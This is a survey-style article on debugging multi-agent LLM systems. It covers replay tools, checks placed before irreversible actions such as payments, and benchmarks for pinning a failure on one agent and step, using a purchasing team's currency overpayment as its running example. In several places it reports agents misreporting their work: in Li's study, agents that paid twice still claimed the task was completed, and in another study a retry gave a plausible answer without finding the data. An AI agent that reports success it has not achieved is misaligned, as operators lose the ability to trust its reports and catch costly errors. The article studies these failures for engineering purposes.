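Rosen and Rosen, who work at the company ThruWire, tested the idea on a policy memo about expanding a health system's remote appointments. They compared it with two ordinary agents. Both agents received the old memo and the current sources, and one also received a note of what had changed. They ran each setup three times per task, always with GPT-5.2.

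In the first task, only some material on staff recruitment changed, and it had no bearing on the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. Both ordinary agents rewrote it every time and usually added recruitment material. The agent with the note about what had changed added such material in all three runs, so the note was not enough to keep it out.

In the second task, the researchers added a requirement that the expansion not increase the budget in its first year. All three setups included this requirement in the memo, but only the graph system kept the intermediate documents consistent with it. It was also the slowest, at 74 seconds compared with 39 and 31 for the other two, because it updated the affected documents one after another.

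The first result follows almost directly from the design, since the graph already specified that the memo didn't depend on recruitment. Getting the graph right is harder. If someone forgot to record that the payment depends on the contract, a corrected currency would never reach the payment agent. Reuse also preserves mistakes, so once the price checker's misreading is in the store, every later run will repeat it until one of that step's inputs changes or someone deletes the saved result.

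### Which steps to fix

One objection to all these constraints is that they remove the reason for using agents. A fixed sequence will fail on the first unusual case, such as the Hong Kong invoice, unless a programmer can write down every step in advance, in which case ordinary software may do the job more cheaply. Rosen and Rosen accept that open-ended exploration may go better without a fixed graph.

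Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, reply that variation matters only if it affects what happens next. They let agents work freely within a limited part of a process and check the result before anything else can rely on it. The operator first decides which properties of a result matter later. If π(y) stands for those properties of result y, two results count as equivalent when

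π(y) = π(y′)

For an invoice, π(y) might consist of the supplier's account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number. Agents could read the documents in any order and word their reports in any way, but the payment would go ahead only if these four values met conditions that the operator had set before the run and that the agents couldn't change.

The check has to come before any irreversible action, such as a payment. The conditions can allow more than one result where several may be acceptable, as with software fixes, but an invoice has only one correct total.

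The reply answers the charge of rigidity well, and a check just before the transfer takes little effort compared with controlling all 40 steps. But it leaves open what the operator should check. The transfer at step 40 could still have passed a check for a valid account, a currency code and an amount within the payment limit. Stopping it would have required a rule that the amount match the purchase order, or that a person decide whenever the currency is missing from the documents. The manufacturer could have written either rule before the first invoice arrived, but only if someone there had thought of the problem.

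## Recording a run and replaying it

A currency check just before the transfer might prevent another overpayment, but the finance manager needs a replay to explain the last one. The harness returns saved results during the replay, so the models don't have to produce the same outputs again.

Only the ordinary software around the models and tools has to behave the same way each time. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built on this principle. Like the scripts in Claude Code's workflows, the surrounding code may not read the clock or draw random numbers directly. In the demonstration included with the software, agents research three companies using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Anyone can repeat the run offline from saved responses in under thirty seconds, and it produces the same 671 log entries each time.

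### How SymTrace works

For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a replay tool for agent teams. It attaches to an existing agent framework without changing the agents or the order in which they run.

While the team works, SymTrace intercepts each request to a model or tool, lets it through, and saves the request, the result and their position in the run. A saved model request includes the full messages, the model's settings and the tools it could use. A saved tool request includes the tool's name and arguments.

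SymTrace then arranges the events in a graph, with an arrow wherever one event used data from another or depended on its outcome. In the purchasing run, arrows would lead from the price checker's report to the orchestrator's acceptance of it, and from there to the payment. If the contract reader worked at the same time as the price checker, no arrow would connect the two, and the graph alone would not show which went first, so SymTrace also saves the order in which the events happened.

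The complete record, or replay bundle, is

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G the graph, O the observed order and R the saved requests and results.

To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the real team with T, s₀ and c. When an agent makes its first request, SymTrace compares it with the first record. Both the position and the content have to match. Position matters because the same request can get different answers at different times, as when an agent checks a bank balance before and after a payment. If the request matches, SymTrace returns the saved result, the framework processes it as if it were new, and the team moves on to its next request. If it doesn't match, SymTrace stops the replay without searching later records for a match.

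SymTrace returns saved results until it reaches a step the investigator chose. It can add advice to the request at that step, and from then on the run uses live models and tools.

Luan and colleagues give four conditions under which a replay faithfully copies the original run before the chosen step. The task, starting state, code and settings must be unchanged. The framework's own operations must be deterministic given the model outputs and tool results. The record must contain everything that affected the team's state, including outside inputs and scheduling decisions. Finally, the replay must check every request before it returns a saved result.

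A record can easily be incomplete, as with the random-number generator in Liu and Lu's replays. Parallel agents add another difficulty, because SymTrace checks the order of events but doesn't enforce it. If two agents make their requests in the opposite order during a replay, the replay stops. This never happened in Luan and colleagues' tests, but those replays reused fewer than four events on average.

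### How often the same failure returns

The tests used 200 web tasks with checkable answers, such as adding up the refunds for canceled orders in an online shop. Teams built with three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) each attempted every task once, using deepseek-v4-flash at a temperature of 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failed run where an error could have been corrected, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final choice. All three had picked the same step in 74% of cases.

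The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure with three reruns from the beginning and three replays that switched to live execution at the marked step. A language model judged the new failure to be the same as the original in 67.97% of reruns and 80.78% of replays. All three reruns reproduced the failure in 41.42% of cases, and all three replays did so in 52.43%.

The replays fell short of 100% even though every reused event matched the original exactly. The main reason is that the marked step runs live, so the model has to make its mistake again. In one task, three replays with identical beginnings led to three different unsupported answers. Outside services can also respond differently, as when Wikipedia answered a request in one original run but rejected it in the replay because of too many requests. The judge also missed some reproductions, which accounted for all five clear mistakes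 found in a check of 72 judgments.

Most of the replays also had little to reuse, since only two or three events came before the marked step in 71% of cases. In those cases, replay's advantage over a rerun was 9.8 percentage points, compared with 17.8 points with four to eight events and 25.7 with nine or more. The trend suggests that replay is more useful on long runs, although nine events is still short compared with the purchasing team's 40 steps or a project that lasts for weeks.

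The step at which a replay should go live therefore depends on what the investigator wants to find out. If the finance manager's replay goes live at step 12, the price checker reads the invoice again and may get the currency right, whereas a replay that goes live at step 13 always includes the misreading.

### Repairs and lucky retries

A team that succeeds on its second attempt may have corrected its mistake or just been lucky. Luan and colleagues compared three ways of retrying the whole task with three ways of intervening once in a replay.

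| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without advice | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun, reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with general criticism of the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

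Reflection and criticism did no better than simply trying again, which suggests that retries succeeded more because of luck than feedback. Luck also played a part in the original successes. When the researchers reran each of 54 successful runs three times, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

A retry can produce an accepted answer without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Neither the original team nor any of the retries found the weather data, and two of the retries reported this. The retry without advice gave the correct answer, 30%, but its output stated that the answer was based on general historical patterns.

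In the most successful method, a set of rules and a language model looked for suspicious steps. SymTrace then replayed the run up to one of them, told the agent what looked wrong and let it continue. Replaying to a random step and giving general advice repaired far fewer failures, so replay alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers changed the choice of step and the advice together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

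The threefold advantage over whole-task retries may not hold for other teams. The study used one model, which failed most of the tasks, and some failures had little to do with the agents' decisions. In the refund task, the agent received a placeholder instead of the shop's address, never saw any orders, and answered 58.99 when the correct total was 406.53. The retry instructions asked only for a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which could have encouraged agents to answer without looking anything up.

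### Correcting the currency at step 12

The finance manager can use the same procedure to test whether the price checker's mistake caused the overpayment. The harness restarts the purchasing team and returns the saved results for steps 1 to 11. At step 12, it returns the price checker's report with only "US dollars" changed to "Hong Kong dollars". From step 13 on, the agents run live, using a dummy bank account and the exchange rate from the day of the payment.

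Editing the report is better for this purpose than advising the price checker to look at the currency again. Advice could make the checker more careful about other things too, and the manager wouldn't know which change had mattered.

Because the live steps can vary, the manager needs to run the corrected replay several times and compare the results with replays in which step 12 keeps its mistake and the agents again go live at step 13. Suppose the team overpays in 18 of 20 replays with the mistake and in none of 20 with the correction. That would be strong evidence that the misreading caused the overpayment. In the two replays where the team paid the right sum despite the misreading, the orchestrator or the payment agent must have caught the error, which suggests that the original team had some chance of catching it too.

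In a similar test, having the orchestrator reject the mistaken report at step 15 would probably prevent the overpayment too, so replay alone can't show which step to blame.

### Turning an incident into a test

Once the manufacturer has added a currency check to its payment tool, it will want to test that the check would have stopped the original payment and that later software changes don't disable it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for such tests. Developers mark each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Chronicle saves the input and output every time a run passes one of these points. In "cut-point replay", the developer chooses which points run live with new code, and Chronicle supplies the saved outputs for the rest.

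For the purchasing team, Chronicle would supply the payment agent's original request to send 78,000 US dollars, and the new version of the payment tool would run live against a dummy account. The test passes if the tool refuses. Developers can repeat the test after every change without paying for model calls, as long as no model runs live.

Chawla and Koul tested six incidents, including an invoice paid in the wrong currency. In another, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the original code and passed once the code had a suitable safeguard. A test that used saved outputs for everything failed on both versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

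They also made 192 small changes to the safeguarded tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The cut-point tests detected 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through again. Most of the others made no difference on the recorded input. A test built from a single incident checks only the code that the incident reaches, so one built from the Hong Kong invoice might miss a fault that affects only Canadian dollars.

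These results show that the mechanism works but don't establish its value for large teams. Each incident had three steps, the models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, safeguards and tests together. Chronicle also can't record parallel tool calls.

### When a replayed agent asks something new

Any change to a run can lead an agent to make a request that isn't in the record. If the corrected price checker requests an exchange rate that no agent looked up in the original run, the replay has no saved answer.

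Khatchadourian's protocol for testing financial agents distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies fixed tool responses. Because the agent may make different requests during a replay, the protocol requires the tester to set a rule in advance for requests that have no matching response. In a test with data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. Supplying the responses in their original order would therefore often have mismatched them with the agent's requests.

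*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) takes a stricter approach with a tool called agrepl. It records a program's network traffic, computes a key for each request, and uses that key to look up the recorded answer during replay. The replay has no outside network access, so a new request can't get a live answer. In 250 replays of five workloads, agrepl reproduced the recorded runs perfectly and cut the median time per step by 98.3%. Because it works on network traffic, it needs no changes to the agent's code. According to the tool's code repository (Taiwrash, *agrepl*), a colleague can download a shared run and reproduce the failure on another machine. However, without network access, the agents can't continue live after a correction, which the test of step 12 requires.

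ActiveGraph can replay a run in two modes. In strict mode, it stops at the first difference from the log. In permissive mode, it uses the log to answer requests already recorded there and makes live calls for new ones. An investigator can also branch from a recorded run, and a branch at step 150 of a 200-step run executes only the steps from 150 onward.

*NovaFabric* describes a replay mode that by default stops with an error if a request has no saved answer or a saved answer goes unused. The operator can choose to continue with a warning instead.

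Durable workflow engines instead use replay to finish a run after a crash. Temporal, one such engine, separates the workflow (the code that sets out the steps) from activities, which do the work. For an agent team, model calls and payments would be activities. If the machine running the workflow fails, another machine reruns the code from the start. Temporal compares the commands the code issues with the saved history and supplies the results of finished activities, so they don't run twice. The workflow then continues live from where it stopped.

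Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* explains that a replay fails with a determinism error if the code no longer matches the recorded history. Mistral AI documents the same behavior for its workflows. Adding a currency check as a new step in the middle of the purchasing workflow could therefore prevent old runs from replaying.

DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility* describes using the same mechanism for debugging. If an agent fails after two hours, a developer can change the prompt and restart the workflow from a chosen step with the earlier results restored, rerunning only the part that went wrong.

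| System | How it finds the saved result | What happens to a new request |
|---|---|---|
| SymTrace (Luan and colleagues) | Position and content | The replay stops |
| Chronicle (Chawla and Koul) | Name of the call and how many times it has occurred | An extra or missing call causes an error, but a changed question can get the old answer |
| Financial-agent protocol (Khatchadourian) | The tester decides | The tester sets a rule in advance |
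| agrepl (Mudasiru) | A key computed from the request | No live answer is possible |
| ActiveGraph (Nakajima) | A code computed from the whole request | The replay stops or makes a live call, depending on the mode |
| Workflow engine (Temporal) | Place in the saved history | An error if it conflicts with the history, a live call after the history ends |

When a replay makes a request that isn't in the recording, stopping is the safest rule if the goal is to show what happened. Finding out what would have happened after a change requires live calls. The worst outcome is for the replay to return a saved answer to a different request, because it then appears to succeed. If the corrected team asked for the Hong Kong dollar rate and received the saved reply to a question about US dollars, the manager could wrongly conclude that the correction made no difference.

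### Storage and secrets

Recording takes little time. Chronicle added 23 millionths of a second per call, while a model call lasts seconds. Recordings also take little space if the recorder avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Each model request normally contains the whole conversation so far, so if every step adds 1,000 tokens, the requests in a 200-step run contain about 20 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. At roughly four bytes per token, saving every request in full would take 80 megabytes, while saving only the new text would take less than one. Even the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes problem would fit in about half a terabyte.

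Saving too little is a more serious problem, as Khatchadourian's own experiment shows. If the test program couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in the last option on its list without recording in the logs that it had done so. For data problems that option was "quarantine", the same decision the agent appeared to reach three times about the negative trade price. An investigator would most want to examine the cases in which the decision changed between trials, but the program rewrote the logs of those cases and left out the tool results.

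But a complete record contains everything the agents saw, which for the purchasing team includes bank details, contract terms and perhaps passwords. Chronicle removes secrets before it writes anything to disk. *NovaFabric* has recording levels that replace certain tool results with a digest, a short code computed from the content. Comparing digests can prove that a result has changed, but a replay can't use a digest because the original result can't be recovered from it.

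The manufacturer therefore has to decide before the run what it may need afterward. It can mask the account number with a consistent substitute and still replay the run, as long as the harness makes the same substitution when it matches requests. If the manufacturer masked the amounts and currencies, the replay would no longer contain the error.

### Actions that must not happen twice

A replay returns the saved message "payment sent" without sending any money. This keeps the manufacturer from paying twice, but it can mislead the agents. If the replay goes live after step 40 with a dummy account, the agents have a message confirming the transfer, but the account shows no transfer. Luan and colleagues note that the live part of a replay must not depend on a change that the replayed part didn't make, unless the investigator restores that change separately.

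Steps that run live during a replay can change things outside it. *NovaFabric* sorts actions into types, such as reading data, changing data and affecting outside systems. If an action has no saved result and would change anything, it runs only with the operator's permission for that type. Tools whose effects are unknown also require permission.

The danger is greatest when an operator restores a real team to an earlier point after an error. Banks and other services often recognize a repeated request by its reference number, or idempotency key, and carry it out only once. Traditional software sends the same number again, but an agent that generates the number itself may write a new one, and the bank then treats the request as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found duplicate transactions in all ten trials with a restored agent and in none of ten without a restore.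 They propose checking each irreversible action against a log after a restore. If the action means the same as one in the log, the agent gets the saved result; otherwise, someone must explicitly start a new branch before the action can proceed. They haven't yet tested this remedy.

Duplicates can also occur without a restore. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) used 25,930 simulated episodes to study agents whose requests timed out. After a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether it failed or is still on its way, and the account shows no payment in either case. Paying again is right if the first request failed, but the agent pays twice if that request arrives later. Repeated checks of the account can't rule out a late payment unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

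The results fit that argument. The strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when an immediate check could show whether it had taken effect, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Allowing an idempotency key on every action that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so agents' own reports are a poor way to find double payments.

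The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. The harness can prevent both by creating the key itself, for example from the invoice number. A payment service like the one in Li's simulation would also reject a second request that had the same key but a different amount, so the manufacturer would need a new key for a legitimate correction.

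### What to publish

Outsiders can check a team's result only if they have the records and settings behind it. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested multi-step language-model systems, including agents. Of these papers, 75% omitted randomness controls, such as seeds and the number of runs, and 61% omitted traces of the intermediate steps. Papers on agents provided an average of 2.8 of the eight items audited.

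The researchers tried to reconstruct the test setup for 20 of the papers and succeeded with two. They used only the papers and their appendices, so a reader with access to the published code might do better. But their breakdown lists none of the 20 as fully specifying its prompts or its sampling settings. Their rule required both, so even the count of two looks too high.

Their proposed remedy is a card with ten fields:

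- the type of system
- the model, its version and its sampling settings
- the prompts that produce the answers
- the prompts or criteria for judging them
- the judging model and how it decides
- the documents the system searches
- the tools and the environment they run in
- the intermediate traces
- the scoring method
- the seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs

For a team of agents, outsiders would also need to know the starting state of files and accounts, which agents the orchestrator created, and the order of events. A bundle like SymTrace's can hold all of this. With the saved responses and the harness code, they could replay the run without paying for the model and check that the published result follows from the record. The publisher should release these records for every run, including the failures.

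Sometimes saved responses are the only lasting way to check a result. Luan and colleagues released their code and traces, but their records identify the model only by the name they used to request it. They couldn't confirm which company had served the model or which version had produced the responses, so nobody can be sure that a rerun of their tests would use the same model.

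## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A replay can test whether the price checker's misreading caused the overpayment, but only after the finance manager has identified that step as a possible cause. Identifying such a step is easy in a 40-step run but hard in a run that lasts for days. The manager also needs a definition of "caused" that two investigators would apply the same way.

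### The decisive error

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step t, and let τ′ be the run that follows if a correct action replaces it. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, the definition selects the earliest.

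In the purchasing run, a different action at step 12, 15 or 40 would have prevented the overpayment. The payment agent made no mistake at step 40, because it only followed its instructions. The first mistake was the price checker's misreading at step 12, and the second was the orchestrator's acceptance of that misreading at step 15.

Examining earlier steps can change which agent and step are identified as the cause. If the price checker's context lacked the supplier's Hong Kong address because the orchestrator left it out at step 5, and if this both caused the misreading and counts as a mistake, then the orchestrator's omission is the decisive error.

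The definition also relies on an unrealistic assumption about what happens after a correction. It keeps the steps before t unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that fixing any mistake makes every later step correct, so the earliest mistake is always decisive, even if it is a misspelled name at step 3 that made no difference. Human annotators avoid this problem by judging which mistakes were serious.

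In a replay, by contrast, the live agents can go wrong again after the correction. The effect of a step is then a difference between two probabilities:

P(failure | step t as recorded) − P(failure | step t corrected)

For step 12, the replay results imagined earlier (18 overpayments in 20 against none in 20) give an estimated effect of 0.9.

The answer changes if we ask which agent could have caught the error. The orchestrator could have caught it at step 15 by checking the invoice. The payment agent was the last to handle the payment, but if it received only an account number and a sum, it had nothing to check them against. In that case, the orchestrator missed the error, even though the best place to add a check is just before the transfer.

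Some benchmarks assign blame in an order fixed in advance. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a model builds a customer-support agent, which then handles test cases. If a timeout or a provider's outage spoils a case, the benchmark attributes the failure to the harness and excludes the case. Otherwise, the builder is blamed if the agent lacks even one rule the case required, and the agent can be blamed only if it had them all. Under that order, the builder is at fault when a purchasing team has no rule for foreign currencies, and nobody needs to compare steps 12 and 15. This method is quick and predictable, but it excuses an agent for mistakes it should have avoided without a rule.

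### A pipeline simple enough for a rule

Finding where an error began is easy if every agent answers the same question and the investigator knows the right answer. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied such a team. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task with that proposal in view, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. The 673 multiple-choice questions covered programming, logic and standardized exams. For each wrong final answer, a rule named the origin of the error:

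| Planner | Executor | Critic | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |

The rule also counts a "repair" when an agent corrects the wrong answer it received, and a "harm" when it spoils a right one.

Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the programming questions, a plain pipeline scored about as well as its last model did alone. Gemini alone answered 99.2% correctly and GPT-4o alone 69.3%. With Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, the team scored 71.7%, but in the reverse order it scored 99.2%. If Gemini planned as well as it answered alone, the later agents turned correct answers into wrong ones on more than a quarter of the questions.

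The team with GPT-4o as critic also reached 99.2% when a structured handoff validated each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format. The gain must have come from the handoff, since labeling an error afterward can't change the answer. On the logic questions, the handoff changed scores by less than four points. The best pipelines beat Gemini alone by little more than one point.

The rule can still identify the wrong agent. If all three answers are wrong, it attributes the failure to the planner, even if the planner chose B and the executor arrived at D through its own mistake. To check whether the executor was at fault, someone would have to give it a correct plan and see whether it still failed. The rule also doesn't work for most real teams, whose agents do different jobs. The purchasing team's contract reader, for example, never states a total that anyone could mark right or wrong.

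### Who&When

For such teams, Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the first benchmark for automated failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent teams. An algorithm designed most of the teams, each for a single question. The longer logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose team of five agents.

Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those cases until everyone agreed.

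Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once and name the agent and step. It could go through the log step by step and stop at the first mistake it noticed. Or it could do a binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contained the mistake until one step was left. For the 40-step purchasing run, the first method would take one question, the second up to 40, and the third about six.

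At best, methods correctly identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. On the hand-designed team's logs, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the long logs but the right step in only 6.90%. The score for agents is higher partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. In most of the logs where GPT-4o named the right agent, a developer using its answer would know which agent to look at but would start with the wrong step.

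### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on the same logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them using only prompting. The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
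| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The unrounded percentages imply that the test covered only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 therefore found the step that caused the failure in just one more long log than Opus 5 did.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all 126 short logs. The models read each whole log at once, with every step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-6 Astra named the step labeled as the cause of the failure in 45 to 50% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 45 to 48%, depending on the attempt and on how the researchers accessed the model. Random guessing scored 12%. When the models could list three steps, the labeled step was among them in 76 to 79% of runs.

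A model asked which step caused a failure can give a different answer when asked again. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test through the same service, Opus 5 named a different step in 9 of the 126 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6. Opus 5's overall score was the same both times, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the changes. An investigator who relies on a model's answer should ask more than once and save every response.

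### Trained tracers and the clues they learn

A trained tracer learns from labeled failures what a decisive step looks like. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, describe a simple one that runs in about nine thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor. It removes the headers that identify the agent and step, then turns each step's text into a list of numbers, φᵢ, based on the words and short character sequences it contains. Training compares the labeled step of each failed run with the other steps of the same run and adjusts a set of weights, w, so that the labeled step gets the higher score:

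ρᵢ = w · φᵢ

RecordRoute scores each step of a new run separately and picks the one with the highest score. It then classifies the error using that step's text and details such as the agent's identity and the step's position.

RecordRoute found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.86% of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. On two sets of natural failures, it found the step in only 27.06% and 37.46% of runs. The second set was the same 126 logs on which GPT-6 Astra reached 45 to 50% without special training. RecordRoute had far fewer natural failures to train on, which may explain some of the drop.

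Most of the rest probably comes from how Who&When Pro produced its failures. Its creators took successful runs, injected an error at one step and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This is the decisive-error test in reverse, and it gives a firmer label than an annotator's opinion. But an injected error may leave traces unrelated to why the run failed.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the logs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, contained no written reasoning after an injected error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time, regardless of the reasoning's content. Small models trained on the labeled runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, started below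 60% but lost only 4 and 9 points.

RecordRoute also seems to rely on such clues. When Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked all the content words, it still found 86.75% of the steps that caused failures in Who&When Pro. On agent frameworks it hadn't seen in training, it found 49.03%, slightly less than the 49.38% found by always blaming the last step. A manufacturer that bought a tracer with a published accuracy of 90% would have little idea how accurate it would be on purchasing runs.

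Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of small open models while the models processed short logs. The probes found the failing step in 37 to 48% of logs, while the same models named it in 11 to 24% with the best prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but often fail to state it. However, the probes learned from labeled failures, so some of their accuracy may come from learning what mistakes usually look like in this dataset.

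### Graphs, reruns and searches

A second family of methods represents a run as a graph, so that a step's score can depend on what came before and after it. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) links the user's question to the first step and each step to the next. It also builds a graph of the agents, with an arrow from each agent to the one that acted next.

For every step, their model combines the step's own text, the steps before it and the steps after it, each with a separate weight. The earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, and the later ones show what it led to. It then summarizes each agent's steps into a description of that agent and uses the description to reconsider the steps. In the purchasing run, this could help it distinguish the price checker's original misreading from the orchestrator's repetition of it.

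On a test with coding, mathematics and general tasks, ASCon identified 81.0% of the agents and 63.3% of the steps that caused failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a prompt identified 54.3% and 32.7%. On the two sets of natural failures, Duan and colleagues measured ASCon's accuracy for steps at 18.8% and 34.9%. One weakness is that the arrows in ASCon's graph follow only the order of the log. The graph connects the report from step 12 to step 15 through steps 13 and 14, even if those two steps belong to an agent that never saw the report. A recorder like SymTrace saves which step used which result, so its graph would link steps 12 and 15 directly.

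Counterfactual reruns test whether changing a suspected step prevents the failure, instead of scoring the step. A system called DoVer, which Xu and Gao mention, edits the blamed step and runs the team again. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers replay a fault on their own agent, apply a fix and check whether the failure is gone. Such tests give the best evidence of cause, but someone has to supply the correct action, and testing many steps requires many runs. Correcting each of the purchasing team's 40 steps in turn, with 20 replays per step, would take 800 replays.

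Having a model shortlist the suspect steps makes this practical. Testing three suspects takes 60 replays, plus some with the original mistakes left in for comparison. If purchasing runs were like the short Who&When logs, the shortlist would include the step experts blamed in nearly four out of five cases. If none of the three corrections made a difference, the manager could ask the model for more suspects.

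All these methods become impractical when the log is too long for a model to read. Binary search doesn't solve this problem. It would need only about 22 questions for the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, but the first would be which half contains the mistake, and a model would need the whole log to answer that properly.

Duan and colleagues mention newer methods for investigating long traces, including SAFARI. In active investigation, the judge is an agent that chooses which parts of the log to open. With the purchasing log, it might start from the transfer and search backward for "78,000". That would lead it to step 15, where the orchestrator accepted the figure, and step 12, where the price checker reported it. The judge could then open the invoice and find that it never specified the currency. The search would take a few lookups however long the rest of the log was.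 This works because the wrong figure recurs in the log, but an agent's failure to read a contract it should have read would leave no text to search for.

### When there is no single culprit

All of these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption. Three experts independently marked every step that helped cause a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For instance, one might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

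The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so the figures overstate how much they would disagree about the earliest decisive one. But the uncertain labels in Who&When also suggest that this step can be hard to agree on. When a current model's answers differ from the labels for half of the steps, some of those answers may be as defensible as the labels.

Some failures also have several sufficient causes. Suppose the contract reader had also independently reported US dollars, and either report alone was enough for the orchestrator to accept that currency. Correcting only one report in a replay would not prevent the overpayment, so neither mistake would be decisive, although together they caused it. An investigator could correct mistakes in combination, but 40 steps form 780 pairs, so the investigator would have to choose carefully which pairs to test.

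A step can also be decisive without being faulty, as with the transfer at step 40. Omissions raise a related problem because no step contains the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines airline tasks in which omissions are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. GPT-4o tended to look for an earlier cause. Explaining the convention to an open model roughly doubled its accuracy, so its low score had come partly from not knowing how omissions were labeled. Even with the explanation, it did worse than a rule that always chose the last step.

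Other faults come from how people set up the team. MAST, a widely used taxonomy, lists 14 ways agent teams fail and groups them under poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. The list includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST draws on more than 1,600 traces and treats coordination and design faults as no less harmful than individual models' errors. MAST classifies whole runs, so it complements a search for the decisive step. The overpayment fits at least two of the 14 failures, because the price checker didn't ask which dollar the invoice used and the orchestrator didn't check the answer properly.

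One way to address these problems is to accept several answers. For each run, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, then compare a model's ranking with the experts'. A perfect match scores 1, and errors near the top lower the score most. On short logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31. On long logs, they scored 0.44 and 0.13. Combining models from different companies raised the best results to 0.82 on short logs and 0.50 on long ones.

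In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results. Their scores only partly support this. Models beat chance by a wide margin under the new scoring but still do much worse on long logs, so the earlier benchmarks' use of a single strict label can't fully explain the poor results.

Accepting several answers can also reward indiscriminate blame. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a run, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A customer whose supplier used the lenient measure might get reports that list every agent as at fault for every failure.

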